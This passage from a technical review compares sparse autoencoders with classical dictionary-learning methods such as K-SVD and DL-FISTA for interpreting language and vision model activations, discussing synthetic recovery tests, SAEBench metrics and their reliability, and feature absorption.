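The linear probe is a regression trained on the true feature strengths, which the other methods don't use. On new combinations of features, DL-FISTA's accuracy was 0.92 where it learned the dictionary well, compared with 0.83 for the probe. The choice of metric also matters, because at 10,000 features the probe's codes had an MCC of only about 0.07, yet its output for feature 1 still separated strong from weak cases well.

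The cosine of 0.25 at 5,000 features may be no better than chance. Most of these experiments use about 2k·ln(m/k) dimensions, where m is the number of features, which gives 125 dimensions for 5,000 features. Among 5,000 random atoms in 125 dimensions, the one nearest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.3. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues also describe the ratio of dimensions to features as fixed in this sweep. With the ratio from the 100-feature problem, there would be about 2,350 dimensions, and the cosine expected by chance would be only about 0.08.

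Varying how many of the 1,000 features were active gave similar results. The oracle remained accurate on new combinations throughout. DL-FISTA beat the linear probe with up to ten active features but performed very poorly with many more. Single SAE coefficients became almost useless for predicting the label on new combinations.

### How good were the SAEs in this test?

The SAEs' MCC levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even with more dimensions than the oracle needed. With 100 features, increasing the training activations from 100 to 1,000 raised DL-FISTA's MCC from about 0.5 to 0.98. The ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 with up to 100,000 activations, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from 0.45 to below 0.1.

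But on the 100-feature problem, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 atoms at a time, although only ten features were active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in experiments that too many active atoms can spoil recovery, so both SAEs might have done better with a stronger sparsity penalty. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what a well-tuned SAE can do.

The TopK SAE is a fairer comparison because it was set to activate the correct number of atoms. With 100 features, it learned a good dictionary, whose atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, about the same as DL-FISTA's. But its encoder selected atoms poorly, and only 49% of those it activated were correct.

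At 5,000 features, the atoms were wrong too. SAE atoms had cosines of about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true features, and these are the shares of active atoms that were correct:

| SAE | Active atoms (true number: 10) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.9% |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.5% |
| TopK | about 10 | 3% |

Picking atoms at random would give 0.2%. According to one figure caption in the paper, the TopK atoms stay above a cosine of 0.9 at every size, but that is hard to reconcile with only 3% of TopK's active atoms being correct.

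### Is the coding step or the dictionary to blame?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues gained little by replacing the encoders of trained SAEs with FISTA, which they attributed to the atoms. The MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the problems it could solve. O'Neill and colleagues had focused on the encoder instead.

The two groups disagree less than they appear to. O'Neill and colleagues also found that solving for new codes didn't help when the SAE had learned the dictionary. It did help when they supplied the true dictionary, as it does for Barin-Pacela and colleagues' oracle. Much of the difference in emphasis comes from the setting each group treats as central.

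Replacing the SAEs' encoders with FISTA also helped somewhat more than the headline result suggests, though the gain depends on the lasso penalty λ. With 5,000 features and the best λ, FISTA raised the MCC for some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the oracle's 0.95. With 100 features, FISTA on the TopK SAE's atoms reached 0.87 on new combinations, about twice what the TopK encoder scored on familiar combinations in the data experiment, although the two figures come from different test sets.

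Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence on atom quality more systematically in *Beyond SAEs*, using 768 dimensions, an average of 60 active features and one million activations. The table shows their results when all features are equally common and there are as many atoms as features.

| SAE | Features | Atoms' cosine with true features | MCC with SAE encoder | MCC with FISTA, same atoms |
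|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the atoms are nearly right, the encoder is the main source of error and FISTA removes most of that error, but it can't help if the atoms are wrong. The table also shows that SAEs can recover thousands of features under favourable conditions, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results alone would not suggest.

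Finding wrong atoms after training doesn't show why they are wrong. The dictionary update uses the codes, so if the encoder picks the wrong atoms during training, the update also moves atoms in the wrong directions. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, and Choi and colleagues built their method on a similar hypothesis.

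Another experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues is consistent with it. On the 100-feature problem, they started DL-FISTA from the atoms of a trained TopK SAE, and the MCC on new combinations rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of dictionary updates. Starting from random atoms, DL-FISTA needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The SAE had therefore brought the atoms close to a good solution, and training with better codes improved them further. But DL-FISTA also updates its atoms differently from an SAE, so the improvement may not come from the codes alone.

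### Does scale or lack of data explain DL-FISTA's failure?

DL-FISTA may have failed at 5,000 features because it had too little training data rather than too many features, since each feature was active only about ten times. Features are active equally often in the 100-feature problem when there are 100 training activations, and DL-FISTA's MCC was only about 0.5 there too. It rose to 0.98 with ten times as much data. Nobody has reported the same tenfold increase for 5,000 features, which would need about 50,000 training activations.

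Choi and colleagues' results suggest that more data would help. Like DL-FISTA, their method, ConSDL, finds codes with FISTA during training. It recovered both atoms and codes almost perfectly with up to 12,288 features, each active about 4,900 times on average. It also did so when some features were much more common than others. However, unlike DL-FISTA, ConSDL refits the active coefficients without the L1 penalty and discourages atoms that are active together from becoming nearly parallel. These two changes may matter as much as the extra data.

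The number of examples per feature can't fully explain the results either. With 1,000 features and a fixed training set, DL-FISTA got worse as the number of active features rose, even though each feature appeared in more examples. Each activation then mixes more features, which makes both the codes and the atoms harder to find.

Differences in training data don't explain the SAEs' failure either. In Choi and colleagues' test, SAEs trained on the same million activations as ConSDL still learned mostly wrong atoms at 12,288 features. The choice of metric explains little of the disagreement between the two earlier studies, since both measured codes and atoms separately and found sparse coding ahead on small problems.

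Vafaii and colleagues add evidence that coding each activation separately matters more when features overlap more. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder and lets overlapping atoms compete to explain an activation. On synthetic data, its advantage over SAEs grew as they packed more features into the same space. They also show that ordinary gradient descent learns rare features slowly, and they rescale the updates to compensate. Online dictionary learning similarly divides each atom's update by the sum of that atom's squared coefficients, which may help when some features are rarer than others.

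Better coding doesn't always lead to better atoms, though. The benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has 16,384 features with very unequal frequencies, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. SAEs that use matching pursuit reconstructed its activations well without learning the true features, because they used the overlap between features to lower the error. Shi and colleagues note that the dictionaries had only 4,096 atoms, so no method could have given each feature its own atom. Matching pursuit is also greedy, so unlike FISTA, it can't drop a badly chosen atom.

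*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also found that SAEs can reconstruct much of the data without recovering the true features. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. The choice of SAE can therefore affect recovery as much as the choice between an SAE and sparse coding.

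### Where is K-SVD?

None of these studies includes K-SVD, and a search found no synthetic test that runs K-SVD and SAEs on the same data. The studies show an advantage for sparse coding with an L1 penalty. K-SVD uses a greedy search and updates the dictionary differently, so it could do better or worse than those methods.

Tests of K-SVD on its own show that it can recover a known dictionary. *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* used 50,000 noisy samples to compare a fast version of K-SVD with one that was trained only on compressed data. The version trained on compressed data eventually recovered most of the atoms, even when that data had a thirtieth as many dimensions as the original.

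The amount of data matters for K-SVD too. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) ran the original algorithm on 128 to 16,384 samples, with a limit of one active atom per sample. As the number of samples grew, the solution near the true dictionary moved closer to it. The problem is much easier with a limit of one than with the 20 to 80 active atoms that Valentin and colleagues use on language models.

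The closest comparison with an SAE comes from *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018). It takes a dictionary learned by K-SVD and finds the active atoms in one pass, by computing inner products and discarding the small ones. This recovered the active features poorly, though better than a random dictionary did. Atoms trained for one-pass thresholding did much better and came close to the result with the true dictionary. A fair test of K-SVD against SAEs would therefore have to run each method with its own coding step, then swap the coding steps to see how much of the difference comes from the atoms.

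## How do the methods compare on real language and vision models?

On real networks, researchers have to judge dictionaries indirectly, by how well the atoms reconstruct the activations, whether a language model can describe what activates each atom, and whether individual atoms track human-labelled concepts. These tests are less conclusive than synthetic ones, but they include K-SVD, which the synthetic comparisons left out.

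### The six SAEBench metrics

The most widely used set of tests for SAEs on language models is SAEBench. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, defined eight metrics and used them to score more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Valentin and colleagues scored DB-KSVD, their scaled-up K-SVD, on six of the eight:

- Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. A score of 1 means no harm, and 0 means as much harm as setting the activations to zero.
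- For automated interpretability, a language model describes an atom from examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other examples do.
- Absorption measures how often the main atoms for a concept fail to respond because other atoms have taken over part of their job. The test concept is the first letter of a word.
- Sparse probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept, such as a profession, from one atom or a few.
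- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the atoms most associated with gender are zero.
- RAVEL tests whether changing some coefficients can alter one fact and leave related ones alone, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still expects Parisians to speak French.

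Suppose the model's average prediction loss is 2.5 with its own activations, 10.5 with those activations set to zero and 2.9 with the reconstructions. Loss recovered is then (10.5 − 2.9)/(10.5 − 2.5), or 0.95.

The last four metrics need concepts that people have labelled in advance, so they test only a small fraction of the atoms. Karvonen and colleagues also warn against combining the metrics into one score, because their scales and noise levels differ.

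### DB-KSVD on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M

Valentin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms with k = 20, 40 and 80, and compared them with SAEs from the SAEBench collection. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Metric | Against ReLU SAEs, 4,096 atoms | Against newer SAEs, 4,096 atoms | With 16,384 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | better | close | similar pattern |
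| Automated interpretability | not better | weaker | Matryoshka version no longer much better than plain DB-KSVD |
| Absorption | better | close | better than almost all SAEs |
| Sparse probing | better, with one exception | close | similar pattern |
| SCR | better | close | similar pattern |
| RAVEL | better | close | similar pattern |

ReLU SAEs are a weak baseline. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests with about 65,000 atoms, ReLU SAEs scored worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and loss recovered. DB-KSVD also came close to the newer designs, which researchers developed to improve on ReLU SAEs, and that result is more informative than beating the baseline.

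DB-KSVD's strong absorption result with 16,384 atoms may partly reflect worse absorption in the SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries for every SAE design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, so DB-KSVD could pull ahead of the SAEs even if its own absorption stayed the same.

With 4,096 atoms, the Matryoshka version of DB-KSVD did better than the plain version on interpretability and absorption, but slightly worse on loss recovered and SCR. Valentin and colleagues see the same trends in Matryoshka SAEs and suspect a more fundamental cause. But Matryoshka SAEs had some of the best SCR scores in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. Those SAEs had 16 times as many atoms, and their advantage on SCR grew with size, so it may be small or absent at 4,096 atoms.

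On Pythia-160M, Valentin and colleagues compared dictionaries of 4,096 atoms on five metrics, leaving out RAVEL because they found no SAE scores for it. The results were similar, and they conclude that their findings extend beyond one model. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that the metrics based on labelled concepts behave quite differently on Pythia-160M, probably because such a small model represents professions or spelling less clearly. A metric based on a concept the model barely represents can't separate good dictionaries from bad ones, so the similar results are weaker support for that conclusion than they seem.

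Valentin and colleagues suspect that near-duplicate atoms in their dictionaries explain why interpretability is the weak point. Negative coefficients are another possible cause, because an atom may respond positively to one pattern and negatively to another, and a single description has to cover both. In their vision experiments, they flipped the sign of any atom with mostly negative coefficients before describing it, and K-SVD scored slightly higher than the SAE. This is only weak evidence because the vision score uses a different procedure, but scoring each atom's positive and negative examples separately on Gemma would be an easy way to test the explanation.

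### Training data and coding steps

The two methods in this comparison also differ in how much data they were trained on. DB-KSVD learned from 2.6 million activations, while Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, about 190 times as many.

DB-KSVD therefore reached similar scores with far less data, though SAEs may not need all 500 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues saved TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points during training and found that many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. That is still 19 times as much data as DB-KSVD used. A direct test would train SAEs on the same 2.6 million activations, but nobody has reported scores for this.

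More data might also help DB-KSVD. Valentin and colleagues stopped at 2.6 million samples because their proxy metrics, relative error and variance explained, no longer improved. But common features dominate both metrics, and a feature active on one token in a million contributes almost nothing to either, so they could level off before the dictionary has finished learning rare features.

Valentin and colleagues also used different coding steps, with matching pursuit for DB-KSVD and the SAEs' own encoders for the SAEs. The SAEBench scores therefore compare complete methods, and a good dictionary with a poor encoder could score the same as a worse dictionary with careful coding. They removed this difference in their vision experiments.

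### DINOv2 with the same coding step

DINOv2 is a family of vision models from Meta that learn from images without labels. Valentin and colleagues took one activation per image, the model's summary vector for the whole image, for about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. This vector has 384 dimensions in DINOv2-S and 768 in the larger DINOv2-B. For each model, they trained a TopK SAE and a DB-KSVD dictionary with 4,096 atoms, then coded the images with matching pursuit in both cases.

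They measured three things:

- variance explained, since a vision model has no next-token loss to recover;
- the accuracy of detecting each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a single atom;
- an interpretability score. GPT-4o-mini described what an atom's eight strongest images had in common. CLIP, a model that links text and images, then rated how well the description fitted 100 other images, and the score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the atom's coefficients.

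| Model | k | Variance explained: K-SVD | SAE | Single-atom probing: K-SVD | SAE | Interpretability: K-SVD | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 16 | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| DINOv2-S | 32 | 0.875 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.915 | 0.817 | 0.723 |
| DINOv2-S | 64 | 0.942 | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.924 | 0.803 | 0.694 |
| DINOv2-B | 16 | 0.765 | 0.747 | 0.846 | 0.924 | 0.804 | 0.794 |
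| DINOv2-B | 32 | 0.817 | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.932 | 0.802 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2-B | 64 | 0.874 | 0.833 | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

K-SVD explains more variance in every row. The gap is large on DINOv2-S, where K-SVD with k = 64 leaves 5.8% of the variance unexplained, against 13.4% for the SAE. Even with 32 atoms per image, K-SVD does slightly better than the SAE with 64.

However, using matching pursuit for both dictionaries isn't neutral, because K-SVD fitted its atoms to codes from matching pursuit, while the SAE fitted its atoms to codes from its own encoder. Using the SAE's encoder for both might favour the SAE, since K-SVD atoms did poorly in the 2018 experiment on thresholded features when a one-pass rule selected them.

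In every row, the SAE is better than K-SVD at detecting classes from a single atom. Its lead shrinks when the classifier can use more atoms. For DINOv2-B with k = 32, the SAE's accuracy is 0.932 against K-SVD's 0.893 with one atom, 0.957 against 0.942 with two, and 0.972 against 0.969 with five. K-SVD seems to contain nearly the same information about the classes but to spread it over more atoms. This is a disadvantage for interpretability, because researchers would like to read a concept from one coefficient.

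Part of the gap could come from how the test selects atoms. For each class, Valentin and colleagues choose the atom with the highest mean coefficient on that class compared with the others. About half of the K-SVD coefficients are negative. If the selection uses signed coefficients, it excludes atoms that mark a class with a strongly negative coefficient.

K-SVD scores higher on interpretability throughout, but for DINOv2-B with k = 32 the gap is only 0.005, averaged over 100 atoms. Without the spread across training runs, we can't tell whether a gap this small reflects a real difference. The K-SVD scores for DINOv2-B also hardly change with k. Valentin and colleagues found that the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the same dominant visual features.

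In one of their examples, a photograph of a cocker spaniel, the five most active atoms stand for chocolate Labradors, groups of dogs, relaxed dogs, black puppies and Scottish terriers. All concern dogs, but none stands for cocker spaniels. For a honeycomb, two of the five fit well (hexagonal patterns and honeycomb structures), but others include text-heavy web pages and red stage curtains. An atom with a clear description can therefore still appear in the codes of images that the description doesn't fit.

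Valentin and colleagues suggest that SAEs work well on high-dimensional activations but struggle as the number of dimensions falls. But both dictionaries have 4,096 atoms, so DINOv2-S has about 11 atoms per dimension and DINOv2-B about five. Greater overlap between atoms could explain the larger gap on DINOv2-S just as well. This would fit the synthetic results of Vafaii and colleagues, whose method gained more over SAEs as features became more crowded. Training dictionaries of about 2,000 atoms on DINOv2-S would help separate the two explanations.

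### Why was the earlier advantage so much larger?

The same research group had earlier reported a far bigger difference. In *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (Valentin, Sindhwan and colleagues, 2025), DB-KSVD recovered about two thirds of the original signal in CLIP activations for a collection of captioned photographs, compared with one sixth for an SAE. The group also reported more diverse and specific descriptions with DB-KSVD. On DINOv2-B with k = 32, DB-KSVD recovers 82% of the signal and the SAE 79%.

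The two studies used different models and images, so K-SVD's advantage could depend on either, but a weak SAE in the earlier study is a more likely explanation. That SAE recovered only a sixth of the signal, which is very low for an SAE. The TopK SAE that Vompa trained on CLIP explained 70% of the variance, about as much as K-SVD did in the earlier study. Vompa used pictures of cats and dogs, which are less varied, and "signal recovered" may not be the same measure as variance explained. Still, the numbers suggest that the first SAE was poorly trained or had unsuitable settings, and that most of K-SVD's advantage disappeared when it was compared with a better one. If the earlier SAE also used its own encoder, switching to matching pursuit for both dictionaries would have narrowed the gap further.

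### A deeper encoder and L1 sparse coding on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues compared the SAE with two alternatives other than K-SVD on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. They trained three dictionaries, each with 16,896 atoms, on 406 million tokens of web text. The first used an ordinary ReLU SAE. The second used an MLP encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third used a form of L1 sparse coding called the locally competitive algorithm, with 100 gradient steps to find the codes for each batch.

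The interpretability scores come from 500 atoms picked at random from each dictionary. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each atom based on the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the output words it promotes or suppresses. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to sort new examples into activating and non-activating ones, and its F1 score became the atom's score.

| Method | Normalised error | Average L0 | Inactive atoms | Median F1 |
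|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| L1 sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder has the lowest error and by far the highest interpretability, with slightly fewer active atoms than the SAE. This is evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder would find unnatural features that people can't interpret. A related worry is that GPT-2 itself doesn't use those features, and these results don't settle that.

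The L1 result is harder to judge. None of the method's coefficients was exactly zero, so the L0 of 18.6 counts only those above 0.00001. By that count it used about half as many atoms as the SAE, which may account for its higher error. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised the method for an experiment of this size and that its lower interpretability probably comes from poor training. Their sparse coding had beaten the SAE on synthetic data, so the tie on GPT-2 may reflect tuning more than L1 coding itself.

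A median F1 score of 0.6 is also low in absolute terms. If half of the examples activate an atom, a judge who always answers "activating" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.67. The explanations for more than half of the SAE and sparse-coding atoms therefore scored no higher than this. The MLP's 0.83 is clearly above it. O'Neill and colleagues leave the reason for the MLP's higher score to further research.

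They also report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856 as evidence that the difference between the three methods is significant. With 500 atoms per method and one score per atom, this statistic can't exceed 1,499, the number of scores minus one. Either they used more than one score per atom or the figure is wrong. The conclusion probably stands, because the gap between 0.6 and 0.83 is large.

### Probing with DL-FISTA codes

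Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested DL-FISTA, which solves a lasso problem for every activation, on eight text-classification data sets from SAEBench. For each data set, they trained one logistic classifier on the codes and another on the raw activations for comparison, then measured accuracy on new texts. The table gives the average accuracy over three random seeds on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms.

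| Data set | DL-FISTA | TopK SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, professions 1 | 96.96% | 95.71% | 96.86% |
| Biographies, professions 2 | 95.53% | 93.55% | 95.28% |
| Biographies, professions 3 | 93.47% | 92.21% | 93.11% |
| Amazon reviews | 91.89% | 89.65% | 91.55% |
| Amazon reviews, sentiment | 96.97% | 95.45% | 96.80% |
| GitHub code | 96.71% | 96.33% | 96.83% |
| AG News | 94.93% | 94.62% | 94.55% |
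| Europarl | 99.87% | 99.50% | 99.94% |
| Average | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

DL-FISTA beats the SAE on all eight data sets, by an average of 1.2 percentage points, which removes about a fifth of the SAE's errors. It beats the raw activations by only 0.2 points on average and does worse than them on two data sets. The SAE codes do better than the raw activations on AG News, though by less than the standard error, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that they never do better.

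On layer 4 of Pythia-70M, with 2,048 atoms, DL-FISTA averaged 92.38% accuracy, and the SAE and the raw activations both averaged 92.21%. (The caption names Gemma-2-2B, evidently by mistake.) The 0.17-point difference is about as large as the variation between seeds for the raw activations, so the three are practically tied on this model.

These results are compatible with the SAE's lead in single-atom probing on DINOv2, because the tests measure different things. A classifier that can use every coefficient will do well if the code preserves the relevant information, even if no single atom represents the concept. The Gemma result therefore shows that DL-FISTA codes lose less information about these labels than the SAE's codes. Finding out whether that comes from better atoms, better coding or a different number of active atoms would require further tests, such as running FISTA with the SAE's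 dictionary at the same L0.

The experiment also doesn't test new combinations of familiar features, where DL-FISTA had its clearest advantage on synthetic data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, and they leave building one to future work.

### K-means on vision networks

According to O'Neill and colleagues, Klindt and colleagues found in 2023 that k-means, the simplest classical method, also scored higher than SAEs on quantitative measures of interpretability when they applied both to the activations of convolutional vision networks.

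K-means gives each activation only one atom, so it can't do the main job of dictionary learning, which is to split an activation into several features. It groups similar activations instead, and if those come from similar images, a person can easily describe each group. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a method has separated features in superposition. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited atoms and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and still reveal nothing about how the model represents concepts.

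### How reliable are the SAEBench scores?

If DB-KSVD and an SAE have similar scores, we need to know how large a difference the metrics could have detected. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma-2-2B SAE five times with different random seeds. Since the SAE stayed the same, any change in its score was noise. From this Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before we can trust the difference at the usual 95% level:

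| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five atoms | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten atoms | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one atom | 0.722 | 0.035 |

Karvonen and colleagues focus on the one-atom version of sparse probing. They found that SAE scores on this test fall within a narrow range, so a threshold of 0.035 hides many of the differences between designs. These figures also cover only the noise in scoring, and retraining the same design with a new seed adds more. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures, including four of reconstruction, reliably distinguished the four designs.

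A precise metric can also measure the wrong thing. To check this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations of SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and added an ideal SAE whose 4,096 atoms and codes exactly match 4,096 of the true features. With ten atoms removed, this ideal SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more removed, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores. Chanin recommends not using SCR, which leaves five of the six metrics that Valentin and colleagues used to evaluate DB-KSVD.

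Sparse probing did better. With a single atom, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the atoms matched the true features. This makes the SAE's lead in single-atom probing on DINOv2 more meaningful, although Chanin's test involved neither K-SVD nor vision models. With 16 atoms, the test was too easy, because nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 even though the average cosine similarity between its atoms and the true features was only 0.56 to 0.79.

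Chanin did not audit absorption, and couldn't run automated interpretability or RAVEL on synthetic data because these need real text or a real language model. But Chanin cites a more basic problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that, on real models, baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

### Do equal scores mean that both methods are near the limit?

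Valentin and colleagues suggest that the similar scores of K-SVD and SAEs on Gemma-2-2B may mean that both are close to the theoretical limit for a problem of this size. This seems plausible at first because the two methods search for a dictionary in very different ways, so if they reach similar scores, perhaps no method can do much better.

Their results on DINOv2-S show that this can fail. With the same number of atoms and the same coding step, the SAE left more variance unexplained than K-SVD at every k, and more than twice as much at k = 64. The SAE was clearly not near the limit of reconstruction there. It might be near the limit on Gemma, whose activations have six times as many dimensions, but we can't assume so.

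Equal scores can also come from insensitive metrics. On probing with 16 atoms, almost all of Chanin's 35 synthetic SAEs scored within 0.01 of the maximum, even though their dictionaries varied in quality and all fell well short of the true one. If random features can match trained ones on some metrics, a tie between two trained dictionaries on those metrics is even weaker evidence that they are equally good.

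A third possibility is that both methods are wrong in the same way. K-SVD and SAEs both assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and both minimise reconstruction error with few active atoms. As described earlier, this objective favours merging features that tend to occur together. Both methods could come close to optimising it, and so agree closely, without recovering what the network represents.

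SAEs may nearly solve the optimisation problem that K-SVD also tries to solve. We could test this by starting DB-KSVD from a trained SAE's atoms and checking whether the error at fixed k falls much further. A large fall would refute the claim, but a small one would support it only weakly, since both methods could be stuck at the same local minimum. Even if the claim is true, another method might describe the model's features better. The SAEBench results can't rule this out, because they include no dictionary known to be correct to compare the scores with.

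### How large and how recent are the tested models?

The language models in these studies are small, and most are old by the standards of the field. GPT-2 Small (2019) has about 124 million parameters, the two Pythia models (2023) have 70 and 160 million, and Gemma-2-2B (2024), the largest, has over two billion. DINOv2-B, a vision model from 2023, has about 86 million.

Researchers have run SAEs on much larger models. Karvonen and colleagues also scored SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million atoms on GPT-4. Neither study compares its SAEs with a classical dictionary, so it is uncertain whether K-SVD would perform as well as SAEs on a model that represents many more concepts.

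Computing time alone shouldn't prevent a trial of DB-KSVD on a larger model. For a model with 8,192 dimensions, about 3.6 times as many as Gemma-2-2B, its complexity formula predicts about 45 times as much computation if the number of atoms and the batch size grow in proportion. An iteration that takes 5.5 seconds on Gemma would take about four minutes, and 40 iterations would take a few hours. Memory use would grow about 13-fold, to roughly 1 terabyte with 128 threads, though using fewer threads would reduce this.

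That calculation assumes only about 14,600 atoms. Matching the size of the largest SAEs would be much harder, because DB-KSVD stores the inner product of every pair of atoms. These would take 4 terabytes for a million atoms, as much as the matrix A in online dictionary learning, and about 1,000 terabytes for the 16 million atoms of the GPT-4 SAE. A version of K-SVD for dictionaries of that size would have to compute the inner products as it needs them, and would lose much of the speed that DB-KSVD gains by storing them.

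## Are the learned atoms stable, distinct and used by the model?

A dictionary can reconstruct activations with low error and still be a poor guide to a network's concepts. Two atoms may represent the same thing, a second training run may produce different atoms, or the network may not use what an atom represents.

### Near-duplicate atoms

Valentin and colleagues measured how distinct the atoms are by finding each atom's largest inner product with any other atom. They plotted histograms of these values for DB-KSVD and for SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Unlike the coherence μ, the histograms show how many atoms have a close neighbour.

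With 4,096 atoms, many DB-KSVD atoms had close neighbours, especially when k was small, and a noticeable group had a neighbour pointing in almost exactly the same direction. The Matryoshka structure made atoms much more distinct in both DB-KSVD and SAEs. With 16,384 atoms, DB-KSVD produced fairly distinct atoms even without this structure.

The histograms may miss some duplicates because the printed formula keeps the sign of the inner product, so it doesn't count an atom and its exact opposite as close. These two atoms are duplicates in DB-KSVD, but in an SAE with non-negative codes they can represent different features.

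A low limit on k might explain the duplicates. Suppose nearly every activation contains a component f with strength 10, plus one of many weaker features with strength 1. An atom that combines f with a weak feature can represent both with one nonzero coefficient instead of two, but two such atoms, 10f + g1 and 10f + g2, have a cosine similarity of 0.99 after rescaling. Lack of space doesn't explain the duplicates, since 4,096 atoms in 2,304 dimensions could in principle all be within about 1° of perpendicular to each other.

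Activations often share a large component because their mean is far from zero. Most SAEs represent this component with a constant vector, which the DB-KSVD model lacks. Training DB-KSVD with and without first subtracting the mean would test this explanation. However, the explanation doesn't account for the smaller number of duplicates with 16,384 atoms.

Valentin and colleagues suspect that duplicate atoms lower DB-KSVD's interpretability scores. The results with 16,384 atoms fit this suspicion, because the atoms learned without the Matryoshka structure were already distinct and adding the structure no longer raised the scores much. But the structure changes more than the number of duplicates, and they can't tell whether it helps by improving the atoms or by making the codes easier to find. A more direct test would be to delete one atom from each near-duplicate pair, compute new codes and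 score the dictionary again.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a specific atom responds in place of a general one on some inputs, as the poodle atom did in the earlier dog example. A dictionary might have one atom for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". If the "snake" atom also includes the starts-with-S direction, it can represent the word without the general atom, which saves a nonzero coefficient. This never causes an error, because "snake" always starts with S. Someone who sees the general atom respond to hundreds of S words would label it correctly but would still be wrong to expect it to respond to "snake".

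In 2024, Chanin and colleagues documented absorption in SAEs trained on language models. According to Bal, they found that changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not remove it.

K-SVD and online dictionary learning have the same incentive, because it comes from sparsity, not the encoder. Signed coefficients can make the result more confusing. In the dog and poodle example, the dog atom was (1, 0) and the absorbing atom was (0.71, 0.71). An activation with a dog strength of 1 and a poodle strength of 1.5 is then exactly −0.5 times the dog atom plus 2.12 times the absorbing atom. Matching pursuit picks the absorbing atom first and then gives the dog atom a negative coefficient, although the picture shows a dog. An SAE with non-negative codes would leave the dog atom at zero.

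The Matryoshka structure works against absorption. If the dog atom is in the first group, it must cover poodles too, so a poodle atom in a later group has little of the dog direction left to absorb.

Vision models can show a related problem when each image patch has its own activation. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe atoms that respond to only parts of an object, with different atoms covering neighbouring patches. They point out that the SAE objective sums a separate loss for each patch, so rearranging the patches does not change the total. The objective therefore does not favour atoms that cover a whole region. The same is true of K-SVD and online dictionary learning, which also sum errors over activations. When Mencattini and colleagues added a spatial term to SAE training, recovery of known concepts improved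 in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but reconstruction of fine detail in real images got worse.

### Do different training runs find the same atoms?

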